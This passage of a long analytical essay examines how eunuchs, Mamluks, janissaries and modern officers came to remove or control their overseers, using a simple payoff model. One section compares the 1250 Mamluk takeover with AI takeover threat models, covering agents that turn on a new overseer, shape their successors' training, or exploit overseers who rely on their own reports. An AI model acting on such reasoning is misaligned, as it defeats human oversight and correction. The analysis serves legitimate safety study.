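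An account in the Chinese Text Project, an online library, describes a coup in 900. Emperor Zhaozong killed several eunuchs and ladies-in-waiting in a drunken rage one night. The next morning, the eunuch commander Liu Jishu, who had already been plotting with three other eunuchs, told the chancellor that Zhaozong was unfit to rule. He made the chancellor and other officials sign a petition asking the emperor to hand over his authority to the crown prince, then marched soldiers into the palace. Although Liu controlled both the troops and the emperor, he still sought a prince to enthrone. Early in 901, officers of the palace army killed Liu and restored Zhaozong.

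These coups fit the earlier analysis. None of the eunuchs tried to take the throne, so H, the value of holding the role, was close to zero for them, yet they still removed emperors. Jingzong punished his eunuchs and Zhaozong killed some of his, and when an emperor is that dangerous to his servants, F, the value of freedom from correction, is very large. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a bar will make an agent accept correction, because the Tang bar seems to have stopped protecting emperors just when they tried to discipline their agents.

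The coups also show that an agent can remove its overseer and still seek indirect control through the next one. A eunuch with an army could remove an emperor he feared and install one he hoped to manage. To prevent this, an overseer must deny the agent any say in who succeeds him, as well as barring it from taking the role itself.

The bar still seems to have protected the Tang imperial family much better than it protected any particular emperor. Eunuchs commanded the palace army for more than a century and left the family on the throne throughout. In 903 Zhu Quanzhong, a warlord who was not barred from the throne, had the palace eunuchs massacred. He killed Emperor Zhaozong the following year and took the throne in 907, ending the dynasty. The court was already very weak, so Zhu might have won even if the eunuchs had survived.

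### Adopted sons

Castration was supposed to ensure that a servant had no family to enrich, but Chinese eunuchs married and adopted children. As early as 129 or 130, a Han emperor allowed eunuchs to leave their titles and land to one adopted son. The bar that kept the eunuch Cao Teng off the throne did not apply to his descendants. His adopted son was the father of the general Cao Cao, and in 220 Cao Cao's son forced the last Han emperor to abdicate and founded the Wei dynasty.

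In 791 the Tang emperor Dezong tried to limit adoption by allowing eunuchs of the fifth rank and above to adopt only one son each, who had to be a relative under the age of ten. By the end of the dynasty, a eunuch named Yang Fugong had reportedly adopted 600 sons, many of them army officers. Hoeckelmann doubts the figure and suspects the historian exaggerated it to make Yang look corrupt. Smaller families are much better documented. An adopted son was usually a cousin or other relative on the father's side, and he often became a eunuch himself and entered the same palace service. A eunuch could not leave his office to his son but could promote him, so careers became almost hereditary, a pattern historians call eunuch dynasticism.

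Adoption also gave eunuchs allies outside the palace. Yu Chao'en adopted the general Shang Kegu, who had once followed An Lushan and never became a eunuch. Military families of modest standing married their daughters to eunuchs or gave them sons to adopt, which created ties between the palace and the provincial armies that eunuchs were supposed to watch.

Many Tang eunuchs weren't especially isolated to begin with. Research since about 2000 shows that most came from the region around the capital, not from slave markets in the far south, as earlier historians believed. In a later article, Hoeckelmann argues that families of officeholders deliberately sent sons into the palace as eunuchs to keep the family in power. A growing number of eunuchs claimed descent from China's great clans. Some of these claims may be false, but a eunuch who belonged to a great clan, or could pass as a member, hardly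 fit Coser's description of the rootless alien.

Adoption made eunuchs harder for an emperor to control, but it also gave them a stake in the dynasty's survival. Indirect control became more valuable to a eunuch because he could now pass on what he gained. But a family that depended on palace appointments would lose them if the dynasty fell, so having heirs gave him a reason to want it to last, much as the prospect of promotion gives Acharya and colleagues' young manager a reason to care about the firm. Hoeckelmann argues that the eunuchs of the great clans, and the many posts that emperors created for them, helped stabilize the late Tang.

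### Who wrote the record

Scholar-officials competed with eunuchs for influence over the emperor, and they also wrote the histories. Tsai thinks they felt threatened by eunuchs and blamed them for the failings of whole dynasties. The two official histories of the Tang give most important people their own biographies but treat eunuchs only as a group, in one chapter of the older history and two of the newer one. Hostility increased under the Song, the next long-lived dynasty, when the historian Ouyang Xiu wrote that eunuchs did deeper harm than women.

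A retirement speech attributed to Qiu Shiliang in the New Tang History shows the problem. In it, he advises his fellow eunuchs to keep the emperor busy with amusements and away from books and scholars, because an emperor who studied the fall of earlier dynasties would start to worry and stop trusting them. The speech describes indirect control very well, but it is also exactly what a scholar-official would want a eunuch to confess, and scholar-officials compiled the history two centuries later.

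Since the middle of the twentieth century, archaeologists have dug up thousands of Tang tomb inscriptions, about a hundred of them for eunuchs, their wives or their adopted children. These inscriptions are eulogies, so their bias is the opposite of the histories'. They praise the dead for their skill in government and war, and never say outright that a man was castrated. But the inscriptions and histories agree about offices and families, and the case for eunuch power rests mostly on those facts. We can therefore accept that eunuchs commanded the palace army and that their adopted sons followed them into the palace without trusting Ouyang Xiu's opinion of eunuchs.

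Claims about the eunuchs' motives are much less certain. The histories describe eunuchs who removed emperors out of greed and malice, but some of these men may have believed they were saving the dynasty from a violent or incompetent ruler. Hoeckelmann accepts that Yu Chao'en may have been sincerely loyal. The evidence therefore shows that barred agents gained control of their overseers, but it gives little indication of whether they intended to.

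### Eunuchs who reigned

Castration stops a man from fathering children but not from giving orders, and at least two eunuchs became rulers in their own right.

Kafur was an African slave who belonged to the founder of a dynasty that governed Egypt in the tenth century. After his master died in 946, Kafur ran the country for two of the founder's sons in turn. When the second son died in 966, Kafur governed in his own name until his death two years later. Agha Mohammad Khan was a Persian chief's son who had been castrated as a boy by a rival of his family. He fought his way to control of Persia and was crowned shah in 1796. He had no children, so he made a nephew his heir, and the family reigned until 1925. He had reigned barely a year when he sentenced some servants to death but put off the execution and let them keep waiting on him. They killed him in the night, though none of them could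 have hoped to become shah.

Kafur had no family, while Agha Mohammad had his tribe's support, but both had soldiers and neither faced anyone strong enough to enforce a rule against eunuchs, so the bar was evidently a convention. In Constantinople, too, people expected an emperor to be physically whole, and rivals mutilated deposed emperors to keep them from returning to power. They cut off Justinian II's nose in 695, but he retook the throne ten years later.

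Conventions can still be powerful. Hoeckelmann calls a eunuch on the throne inconceivable even for the Tang, the dynasty that saw China's only female emperor. Eunuchs could adopt heirs, so childlessness cannot explain this. A likelier explanation is that a eunuch who declared himself emperor would have given every provincial general an excuse to march on the capital. If eunuchs instead chose the emperor, the generals could go on obeying him, at least in name. A bar of this kind lasts as long as other people are willing and able to enforce it, so it might fail without warning even if the agent has not changed.

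### The slave soldiers who took Egypt

A Mamluk was a slave soldier, and the word means "owned". From the ninth century on, Muslim rulers bought non-Muslim boys from beyond their borders, most of them Turks from the steppe, and converted them to Islam. The boys spent years learning to ride and fight, and usually received their freedom afterward. They had no family or tribe in the country where they served. Blaydes (2018), in *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt*, cites the historian Carl Petry's view that the aim was to create loyalty through isolation.

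Isolation from everybody else made the Mamluks close to one another. They had trained together and often thought of their comrades as a family. Coser's argument applies to a single foreigner at court, who has only the ruler to depend on, but it is much weaker for a thousand foreigners who share a barracks and can depend on one another.

Al-Salih Ayyub, sultan of Egypt in the 1240s and a great-nephew of Saladin, distrusted his relatives and bought more Mamluks than his predecessors had. He housed up to a thousand of them on an island in the Nile. In 1249 Louis IX of France invaded Egypt, and al-Salih died during the war. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, a former slave, concealed his death and ran the government with the help of a eunuch and the senior commanders. The Mamluks played the leading part in defeating the French and took Louis prisoner.

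Then al-Salih's son Turanshah arrived to claim the throne. He gave offices to followers he had brought and threatened his father's officers. Medieval chroniclers tell a story that he would get drunk, slice the tops off candles with his sword and name a Mamluk at each stroke. On May 2, 1250, the Mamluks killed him.

The Mamluk officers ended the dynasty in stages. They made Shajar al-Durr ruler, then replaced her with a Mamluk officer named Aybak, whom she married. When supporters of the old family objected, the officers gave Aybak a child from that family as co-sultan. Within a few years they had removed the child, and from then until 1517 the sultans of Egypt were Mamluks or their descendants. Tang eunuchs had ruled through emperors for generations because they could not take the throne themselves. The Mamluks could move from indirect control to the throne because their slave origin was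 embarrassing but did not disqualify them. Their victory over a Mongol army in Palestine in 1260 soon gave them a strong claim to rule despite that origin.

The Mamluks had apparently been loyal to al-Salih, who had bought, trained and promoted them. His son Turanshah inherited his position but not their loyalty. An arrangement that ties an agent to one overseer can therefore fail when someone else takes over that role.

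### Land grants and the Mamluks' sons

Once in power, the Mamluks imposed their own bar on who could rule. Blaydes reports that under what one historian calls the "basic law" of the sultanate, only a Mamluk could hold political and military authority, and a Mamluk had to be foreign-born. The sons of Mamluks were born in Egypt as free Muslims, so they did not qualify. Every generation of the elite therefore had to come from the slave markets.

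The same principle applied to land. The state controlled most of Egypt's farmland and granted the revenue from it to soldiers for as long as they served. An officer might receive the revenue of one to ten villages, keep about a third and pass the rest to his men. He lived in Cairo, he might have to exchange his villages for others, and his sons almost never inherited them. This stopped officers from building up local power. It also gave them little reason to spend money on villages they could not keep, so they were likely to neglect the land in the way that worried the Roman lawyers.

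Like the usurpers in Gehlbach's model, new sultans needed deputies they could trust. They usually bought Mamluks of their own, promoted them and pushed out their predecessor's men. The bar on sons was not always enforced for the throne itself, though. Descendants of the sultan Qalawun, who died in 1290, held it for most of the following ninety years. Many of them were children, and senior officers governed for them.

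Ordinary officers wanted to provide for their sons too. Some sons joined an auxiliary force with poorer land grants, and others became scholars. A powerful father could do better by returning his land to the army office, buying it back as private property, and turning it into a religious endowment, whose income the state could not easily seize. The deed named his descendants as the endowment's paid administrators.

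Blaydes compares land surveys from 1376 and 1480 and finds that the share of land granted to soldiers fell while the share in religious endowments rose. Each endowment protected one family and left slightly less land to pay the army. She argues that this weakened the sultanate and made it vulnerable to invasion, and the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. The surveys show that the rule against inheritance gave officers a motive to take from the state what they could not leave to their sons directly, but two surveys a century apart can't establish how much the endowments mattered compared with plague, changes in trade, or the Ottomans' guns. Tang eunuchs had adopted heirs because they could not father any, whereas the Mamluks had sons and used endowments to leave them money.

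### A comparison with training AI systems

The Mamluks' story resembles the kind of AI takeover that safety researchers worry about. A ruler acquires agents with no prior loyalties and trains them for years to be capable and obedient. He gives them more responsibility because they do the job better than anyone else. During a crisis, a new overseer threatens to remove them, and they remove him first. Their earlier service had not shown what they would do in that situation, because they had never faced it.

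Before 1250, a ruler outside the Mamluk corps decided which boys to buy and how to train them. Afterwards, Mamluk sultans made those decisions, so the rule that kept Mamluks' sons out no longer limited the power of the group as a whole. Each Mamluk lost his position at death, but the corps continued for more than two and a half centuries. An AI agent might likewise have a short working life but considerable influence over the data, tests or training of its replacement, and a bar that applies only to the individual agent would not prevent that influence.

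The comparison has limits. Mamluks were people whom slave traders had taken from their families, and they wanted wealth, safety and a future for their children. Training did not create those wishes and could not remove them. An AI system may want none of these things, or its training may give it aims that nobody intended. Mamluks also came to trust one another through years of living together in barracks, while copies of one AI model might find cooperation much easier or might have no interest in it. The takeover of 1250 shows that an agent can be loyal through years of training and service and still turn on a new overseer, but it doesn't show how likely an AI system is to do so.

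### Slave armies and short reigns

Slave soldiers may have made rulers less secure in general. *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) compares how long monarchs stayed in power in Western Europe and the Islamic world. Reigns were similar in length in the eighth century, but after that Christian kings lasted longer and longer compared with Muslim sultans. The Mamluk sultanate is an extreme case, with about fifty sultans in 267 years, an average of between five and six years each.

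Blaydes and Chaney attribute the difference to how rulers raised their armies. A European king needed his barons, who had their own land and soldiers, so he had to bargain with them and accept limits on his power. Those limits made rebellion less necessary, and reigns grew longer. A sultan with an imported army could ignore the local notables' demands, but they had no means of restraining him and little reason or ability to protect him from his own soldiers.

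This reverses the usual argument for the bar. Rulers chose men without local roots to avoid depending on powerful subjects, but such subjects may have kept other rulers safe. The evidence is a broad correlation, though, and Western Europe differed from the Islamic world in many ways besides how it recruited soldiers. Broadstreet's *Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy* reports that political scientists and economists have cited the paper hundreds of times, while historians seem to have ignored it. Historians would probably dispute the paper's account of how European armies developed, since kings relied on levies long before Charlemagne. If the paper's timing is wrong, feudal armies are less likely to explain the longer reigns.

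The finding is also about individual rulers, not dynasties or states. Mamluk sultans fell often, but the system that produced them lasted longer than most European dynasties. In terms of the payoffs described earlier, the throne was valuable and open to any senior Mamluk, so every sultan had many potential successors among his own officers.

### The janissaries

The Ottoman sultans also built an infantry force of slave soldiers, the janissaries, originally by taking boys from Christian families in the Balkans. The janissaries became powerful enough to remove sultans, but they never took the throne themselves. In 1622 they deposed Osman II, who was planning to replace them with a new army, and his enemies strangled him. They also helped to bring down Ibrahim in 1648, Mustafa II in 1703, Ahmed III in 1730 and Selim III in 1807. Each time, another member of the same family became sultan, and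 the family reigned for about six centuries.

By strong convention, only a male descendant of the founder, Osman I, could be sultan. In the seventeenth century the janissaries often fought the palace cavalry. The two sometimes joined forces to kill the sultan's favorites and leading eunuchs, but neither would have accepted a sultan from the other's ranks, so each would have enforced the convention against the other. The janissaries could also make money by replacing one sultan with another, without taking the throne themselves, because a new sultan customarily paid his troops an accession bonus.

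To replace a sultan, the Ottoman slave soldiers needed another prince. Until about 1600, sultans commonly had their brothers killed on taking the throne, which left few alternatives. Later sultans usually kept their male relatives alive but confined in the palace. This was more humane, but it gave anyone who wanted to depose the sultan candidates to replace him.

The bar on janissaries taking the throne had protected the Ottoman dynasty for centuries, but it protected Mahmud II only once there was no other prince to replace him. In 1808 the janissaries rose against him while his deposed brother, Mustafa IV, was still alive in the palace. Mahmud's side killed Mustafa, which left Mahmud as the last male of the dynasty. The janissaries could defeat his troops, but they had nobody to put in his place, so they let him keep the throne.

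By then the janissaries were no longer an isolated corps. They had won the right to marry, gone into trade and enrolled their sons. Mahmud spent years building an artillery force loyal to him, and in 1826, when the janissaries mutinied against another attempt to reform the army, he had it shell their barracks and abolished the corps.

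## Military promotion rules and why they weaken at senior ranks

Modern armies stop soldiers from seizing their superiors' jobs without castrating or enslaving anyone. Nearly every soldier can hope for promotion, but can't earn it by getting rid of a superior. This works so well for sergeants and captains that few people think of it as a safeguard. It works less well for generals, because a general's superior may be the head of state.

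### Sergeants and captains

An army has two sets of ranks. Enlisted soldiers start as privates and can rise to sergeant and then sergeant major. Commissioned officers start as second lieutenants and can rise through captain, major and colonel to general. Even the most senior sergeant ranks below the newest lieutenant, although a sensible lieutenant takes the sergeant's advice seriously.

Suppose a sergeant kills the captain who commands his company. The company's next most senior officer, usually a lieutenant, takes over at once, and officers higher up choose a permanent replacement. In battle, a sergeant may have to lead the company if none of its officers can, but he remains a sergeant. To become a captain, he would first have to earn a commission and serve as a lieutenant.

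In the notation used earlier, the value of holding the overseer's role (H) is zero for the sergeant, but the value of freedom from correction (F) is not. During the Vietnam War, American soldiers attacked their own officers and sergeants hundreds of times, often with fragmentation grenades. An enlisted man who attacked an officer could not have expected to get the officer's job. Some attackers wanted to escape a leader who took risks with their lives, and others resented discipline or had a personal grudge.

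Separate promotion ladders for enlisted men and officers also depend on senior officers to enforce them. In Cuba in September 1933, sergeants and other enlisted men took over the army's main barracks, and the government and the army's high command fell. Fulgencio Batista, a sergeant, could then skip the officers' ladder because nobody was left above him to object, and within days he was a colonel and the army's chief of staff.

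### Promotion by a board

A major is already on the same career path as his colonel, so he needs a different kind of bar. If colonels could promote whomever they liked, a major would have good reason to replace a hostile colonel with a friend. American law gives promotion decisions to people outside the unit. The U.S. Code's *Composition of selection boards* requires each board to have at least five officers from the candidates' own service, all senior in rank to them. According to RAND's *Promotion Boards*, the civilian secretary in charge of the service sets the number of promotions, and the board picks the best-qualified candidates. The colonel can't promote the major himself, but he still has some influence because the board reads his evaluations of the major.

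According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the board's list goes to the service secretary, then to the secretary of defense and the president, who nominates officers subject to Senate confirmation. The law also forbids officials to "censure, reprimand, or admonish" board members over their recommendations. These rules make indirect control less valuable to an ambitious major, because a friend in the colonel's job could give him a few good evaluations but not a promotion.

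Promotion boards protect officers from favoritism only if the people above the boards respect the boards' choices. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth delayed or blocked some senior officers' promotions and removed others early. Nevitt (2026), in *Can the Secretary of Defense Remove Admirals from a Promotion List?*, argues that the legal questions go far beyond the careers of the officers involved. Congress now requires notice when the secretary or the president removes a name from a board's list for any reason except misconduct.

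When a secretary can block promotions, every officer has a personal stake in who the secretary is. An officer whose career depends on one person has more reason to help bring in someone friendlier, so the secretary's greater control over officers may not mean better oversight.

### Up or out

Most American military officers cannot stay at the same rank indefinitely. According to RAND's *Failure of Selection for Promotion*, the Army requires officers to leave if they twice fail to win promotion to captain, major or lieutenant colonel, and the other services have similar rules with some exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Officer Personnel Management* notes that if Congress authorized fewer senior posts, promotion would probably slow and more officers would have to leave.

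This "up or out" system keeps officers from spending decades in one post and building a personal following there. It also makes an officer's future depend on the next promotion board, which is unlikely to promote a mutineer. Its weakness is that an officer who has twice failed to win promotion knows his career is over. The value to him of staying loyal, L, has fallen, and he may still command troops for some months.

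These rules weaken at senior ranks. The U.S. Code's *Failure of selection for promotion* applies only below the rank of colonel, or captain in the Navy. Officers at or above that rank face mandatory retirement instead. Boards still choose one-star and two-star generals, but the president picks three-star and four-star generals with the Senate's consent. Some of the most senior, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff, serve at the president's pleasure. Generals at this level therefore have much the same dependence on one person that boards are supposed to prevent at lower ranks.

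### The secretary of defense

In the United States, a separate rule keeps generals from moving straight into the civilian post above them, secretary of defense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Position of Secretary of Defense*, the secretary and the president hold the only two civilian positions in the military chain of command. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 113* requires the president to appoint the secretary "from civilian life." Former regular officers are eligible only after seven years off active duty, or ten if they were generals or admirals.

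*Statutory Restrictions on the Position of Secretary of Defense* (McInnis, 2017) traces the rule to the National Security Act of 1947, which set the wait at ten years. Congress reduced it to seven years in 2008 and restored the ten-year wait for generals and admirals in 2021.

Suppose a general wants the secretary's job and could force the secretary out by leaking damaging documents. Without the rule, he might retire and have the job within months, but the rule makes him wait ten years. If he values the job at 60 now, and values it 10% less for each year he waits, even a guaranteed appointment in ten years is worth only about 21 to him. The appointment is also far from certain, since he would need a president who still remembered him and wanted him. The rule therefore removes most of what he would gain by forcing the secretary out, without excluding anyone for life.

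However, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Restrictions Relating to Prior Military Service of the Secretary of Defense*, the bar is an ordinary law, which Congress can change or suspend for one person. It did so for George Marshall in 1950, James Mattis in 2017 and Lloyd Austin in 2021. Mattis had retired in 2013 and Austin in 2016. Congress has agreed every time a president has asked, so in practice the bar is closer to a requirement to get permission. It still offers some protection, because a general who wanted the job would need support from the president and both houses of Congress, and he has no command over any of them.

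A similar seven-year rule covers the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force. President Trump nominated Hung Cao, a former naval officer, as Navy secretary in September 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *Cao needs special waiver from Congress to become Navy secretary*). Cao needed a waiver to take the job permanently, but he had been doing it as acting secretary since April. Senators were still questioning him in November (Brest, 2026, *Cao hearing allows Senate lawmakers to ask about Iran war*). A bar that covers only permanent appointments can still let someone it excludes do the job for months.

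The law has no waiting period for the presidency. Dwight Eisenhower left active duty at the end of May 1952 and lawfully won the presidential election that November, though voters could have chosen someone else. The defense secretary rule isn't much use against a general who plans to overthrow the president, because a rule about appointments won't deter someone willing to break the law.

### Who succeeds in a coup

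In many countries, a general who removes the president can take his place. Soldiers in Guinea-Bissau seized power in November 2025. *Guinée-Bissau : un an après le putsch, les militaires verrouillent le pouvoir* (Ndong, 2026) reports that a year later, General Horta Ntam was transitional president and the junta had postponed the promised elections indefinitely.

Samuel Doe was a master sergeant in the Liberian army when he led a group of soldiers who killed the president in 1980, and he became head of state. Killing a captain would not have made him a captain, mainly because officers above the vacancy would still have decided who filled it. No one remained above the presidency to make that decision.

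Coups led by senior officers succeed much more often, though. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) presents data on 477 military coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2017. It counts an attempt if officers of the regular armed forces openly and unconstitutionally tried to replace the country's leader, and a success if the plotters held power for ten days. "Combat officers" led 286 of the attempts and succeeded in 29% of them. "Elite officers" led the other 191 and succeeded in 76.4%.

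"Elite" here means a political insider, such as a defense minister from the military, a chief of staff, the head of a service or a member of a ruling junta. Every other officer counts as a combat officer, whatever his rank. Albrecht and colleagues chose this definition partly because some armies have promoted so many men to colonel and general that rank no longer indicates power. At least 49 of the combat officers' coups had a general among the plotters, and at least 40 of the elite coups involved no general.

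The 1952 coup that Gamal Abdel Nasser led against Egypt's king counts as a combat officers' coup because he was a colonel outside the political elite, even though a general, Muhammad Naguib, took part. Nasser's move against Naguib in 1954 counts as an elite coup because he belonged to the junta by then, although he was still a colonel.

This definition limits what the figures can show about bars. Many elite officers already hold part of the power they are trying to seize, and a junta member lives under a government in which soldiers can rule. The data therefore compare people near the ruler's role with people far from it, rather than officers whom a bar keeps out with officers whom it doesn't.

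### What the success rates leave out

Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters act as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate of coups mainly reflects how much risk they were willing to take. It doesn't measure how tempted officers are to rebel, so it doesn't show that senior officers are more disloyal.

The payoffs from the earlier example show why. An officer prefers a coup to loyalty only if p, the chance of success, is above

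(L + c)/(H + F + c).

With the earlier figures, where L is 10, c is 30, H is 60 and F is 20, he needs at least a 40/110, or 36%, chance of success. A general with a comfortable life to give up might have an L of 50. If the other figures are the same, he needs at least 80/110, or 73%. The general is harder to tempt, but if both men act as soon as their odds are good enough, his attempt is about twice as likely to succeed.

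The number of attempts is also inconclusive. Combat officers led about 60% of them, but they far outnumber political insiders. If an average army had, for illustration, 20 political insiders and 2,000 other officers, the insiders would have led attempts about 67 times as often per person. That difference could come from better opportunities as easily as from greater ambition. The data also leave out officers who considered a coup and decided against it, which is the result a bar is meant to produce.

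### Coups as coordination

To explain why rank helps, the political scientist Naunihal Singh divides plotters into three levels in *Seizing Power* (2014). Generals usually lead coups from the top. Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who run the fighting units, lead coups from the middle, and enlisted men and officers up to captain lead coups from the bottom. Both of Nasser's coups would count as coups from the middle if his own rank decided the level.

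Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what he expects the others to do. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) contrasts this with two older views, that a coup is a battle the stronger side wins or that it is a kind of election among soldiers. Singh interviewed officers who had been on both sides of coups in Ghana. Most said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They wanted to end up with the winners and to avoid getting their men killed.

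For example, suppose that a unit commander gains 20 by joining a coup that succeeds, loses 30 by joining one that fails, and gets nothing by staying out. He will join if he thinks the chance of success is above 60%. Commanders may put the chance at 70% if the chief of staff announces that the army has taken power, but at 30% if a captain does. They would then join the chief of staff, which makes his announcement true, and stay out of the captain's coup, which fails. This can happen even if the two men started with equal support, because commanders find the chief of staff more believable.

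Singh calls it "making a fact" when coup plotters convince others that they have already won. This is why plotters hurry to the radio station, and why they should use the airtime to announce their victory as already complete. A general may hardly need the radio, because he can spread the same impression through his contacts and the chain of command.

Reviewers have questioned how much this explains. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, points out that higher rank might bring more military force. Colonels and majors control troops more directly than generals do, which weakens that objection, but generals can still give orders to colonels. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* describes a failed 1967 coup in Ghana whose leaders confused senior officers but were arrested by mid-level officers loyal to the government. The coup's failure seems to owe more to loyalty than to coordination.

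High rank is also not enough to seize power if people don't expect orders to be obeyed. The plotters in Moscow in August 1991 had the support of the most senior officers, but Boris Yeltsin's side convinced people that the plotters were old men whom nobody would follow. The plotters doubted that their troops would obey and called off an attack on the parliament, and the coup failed.

In Orbach's example from Japan, lieutenants and captains led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo in February 1936 and murdered political and military leaders. They hoped to gain indirect control by surrounding the emperor with advisers of their choosing. Taking the throne themselves was unthinkable. Some senior generals sympathized and others wavered, but the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt, and it collapsed within days. The belief that made taking the throne unthinkable also gave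 the emperor's order its force. The Tang emperors were much easier to overrule, partly because their eunuchs controlled the palace army.

### Why the top is different

A loyal major can hope to become a colonel, but a general at the top rank can rise no further, so the prospect of promotion, which kept him in line for thirty years, no longer motivates him. A ruler who wants to keep him loyal has to rely on his salary, pension and reputation, which he may value more than the major values his prospects.

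Senior officers are also better placed to take the job of a superior they remove. If a captain is killed, the officers above him choose his replacement, and they are very unlikely to choose his killer. A ruler has no superiors to choose a successor, so whoever controls the troops in the capital may be able to take the job, as the Mamluks did in Egypt. The law may name a successor or bar coup leaders from standing for office, but someone has to enforce it against an army. A minister or junta member is even better placed to take over, because people are already used to taking orders from him.

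In a student project described in LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, the military's influence in government was the best predictor of coup risk, more than six times as important as the next variable. Some of that influence may come from earlier coups, so it is hard to say how much of the risk the influence itself causes.

Command also makes it easier to organize people. A chief of staff can telephone the commanders of other units at night without arousing the suspicion a captain would, because he calls them all the time. He can also hold meetings, move units and put friends in charge of the regiments near the palace as part of his normal work. This raises p, and a rule about who may hold the ruler's office does not lower it.

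Supervision also tends to be weaker at senior ranks. A captain sees his battalion commander most days, and that commander has superiors who would notice if the company stopped obeying. A chief of staff may have only a minister and a president above him. Both have other duties, and much of what they know about the army comes from the chief of staff. An AI agent that does senior work could be in the same position if its overseer relies on it for reports about its own work.

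These conditions often occur together, but they need different remedies. The American rule on secretaries of defense makes a nearby vacancy less attractive, but it neither stops a general from organizing his colleagues nor gives him another supervisor.

### Rival forces and weaker armies

Rulers who want more protection often create a second armed force, such as a presidential guard or a militarized police, outside the army's command, which political scientists call counterbalancing. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, used sixteen case studies and data on security forces from many countries, and found that coups against rulers with such forces were less likely to succeed. The extra forces helped mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, rather than by making it harder for plotters to coordinate, as Singh's theory might suggest.

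Guards can also protect the ruler in person. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews, 2025) finds that coups from 1950 to 2017 were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader, and that a presidential guard makes capture less likely. Orbach's account of Turkey's failed 2016 coup shows why capture matters. The rebels seized a major television station, but President Erdoğan was still free and spoke to the country through an aide's iPhone. Crowds then surrounded the rebels' tanks.

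But counterbalancing doesn't reduce the number of coup attempts. In an interview in Hamilton College's *De Bruin book addresses hot topic*, De Bruin says it can even provoke them, because soldiers resent the rival force, and that it makes a coup more likely to turn into a civil war. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* describes one case from De Bruin's book, Ghana from 1960 to 1966. President Kwame Nkrumah built up his own guard regiment. Army officers resented its privileges and overthrew him in 1966 while he was abroad.

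The model can account for this result. Suppose that a new guard reduces an officer's chance of success from 40% to 32%. With the earlier figures, he needed a 36% chance to attempt a coup, so the guard should deter him. But if resentment lowers L from 10 to 5 and raises F from 20 to 30, he needs only 35/120, or 29%, so he still attempts the coup, although it is less likely to succeed.

A rival force also puts another commander next to the ruler. In Niger, General Abdourahamane Tchiani commanded the presidential guard until 2023, when he used it to detain the president and take power. In August 2026, young soldiers mutinied against his junta. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026) reports that many of them had been fighting jihadists and were angry about how badly the war was going. They outnumbered the guard and held out at an air base in the capital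 until Russian troops joined the fighting on the junta's side. Two weeks later, according to ABC News' *Niger’s junta leader appoints new head of military following mutiny* (2026), Tchiani had replaced the chief of the armed forces. Tchiani had succeeded from a post close to the president where the soldiers outside the guard failed, but the guard could not defeat them alone.

Rulers can instead make the regular army less able to organize a coup. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge describes how rulers who fear coups tend to promote officers for loyalty, restrict large training exercises, insist on approving small decisions, and discourage commanders from talking to one another. These practices make a coup harder, but they also tend to make the army lose battles, because winning requires skilled officers, realistic training, quick decisions and units that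 can work together.

Talmadge compares North Vietnam with South Vietnam, and Iran with Iraq. The Iran-Iraq War of 1980 to 1988 is especially useful because Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, changed his methods partway through. His army fought poorly for years under tight political control. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, he let some units train seriously and gave their commanders more freedom. In 1988 those units retook Faw in less than two days. The country and ruler were the same, so it is hard to blame the earlier failures on Iraqi society or equipment alone. However, Iraq also used chemical weapons and had far more tanks than Iran, and both contributed to the victory. After the war, Saddam pushed aside some of the generals who had won it.

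## Term limits, and who takes over when the overseer's role falls vacant

A term limit restrains the person who already holds a post, unlike promotion rules and rival forces, which restrain subordinates who want it. It limits how much power a president can build up by preventing him from succeeding himself, but it does not by itself stop his deputy from taking over. It may even help the deputy, because it guarantees a vacancy on a known date.

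In Mexico, presidents could serve only one six-year term, but from 1934 to 2000 each one picked his successor from his own cabinet. Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, counts eleven peaceful transfers of power under this system.

An overseer can also limit how long an agent serves. In Shih and colleagues' model, a lieutenant becomes more dangerous with each crisis he resolves. A fixed term would remove him before he was strong enough to take over, though the ruler would lose his experience.

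### Renewable terms, single terms and enforced gaps

A president with a renewable term can be re-elected, up to some maximum. An American president, for example, can be elected only twice. A president with a non-renewable term, like Guatemala's single four-year one, has no hope of re-election from his first day in office. A cooling-off rule makes a president leave office for a while but lets him come back. Russia's constitution used to allow two terms in a row and then require a gap.

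Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a term limit that lets them return to office later. The hope of returning raises L, the value of staying loyal. The time between terms also lets other politicians build support. Dixon and Landau therefore doubt that the American lifetime ban is the best model for protecting democracy. But a president who expects to return also has a strong reason to control whoever holds the office in the meantime.

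### How presidents stay on

In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) examined 234 cases in 106 countries since 2000 in which a president's last permitted term was due to end. They found 60 attempts to get around the limit. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their last term tried, and outside the strongest democracies about half did. Most of these presidents had first come to power by winning an election.

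Not one of them simply ignored the constitution. They used these methods instead:

| Main method | Attempts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 60% |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 100% |
| Ask the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 33% |
| Delay the election | 3 | 100% |

The success rates reflect differences between the presidents as much as differences between the methods. All sixteen attempts to abolish term limits by amendment succeeded, while eleven of the fifteen attempts to add one more term failed. Versteeg and colleagues point out that this is probably because a president strong enough to abolish the limit will do so, while a weaker one asks for less.

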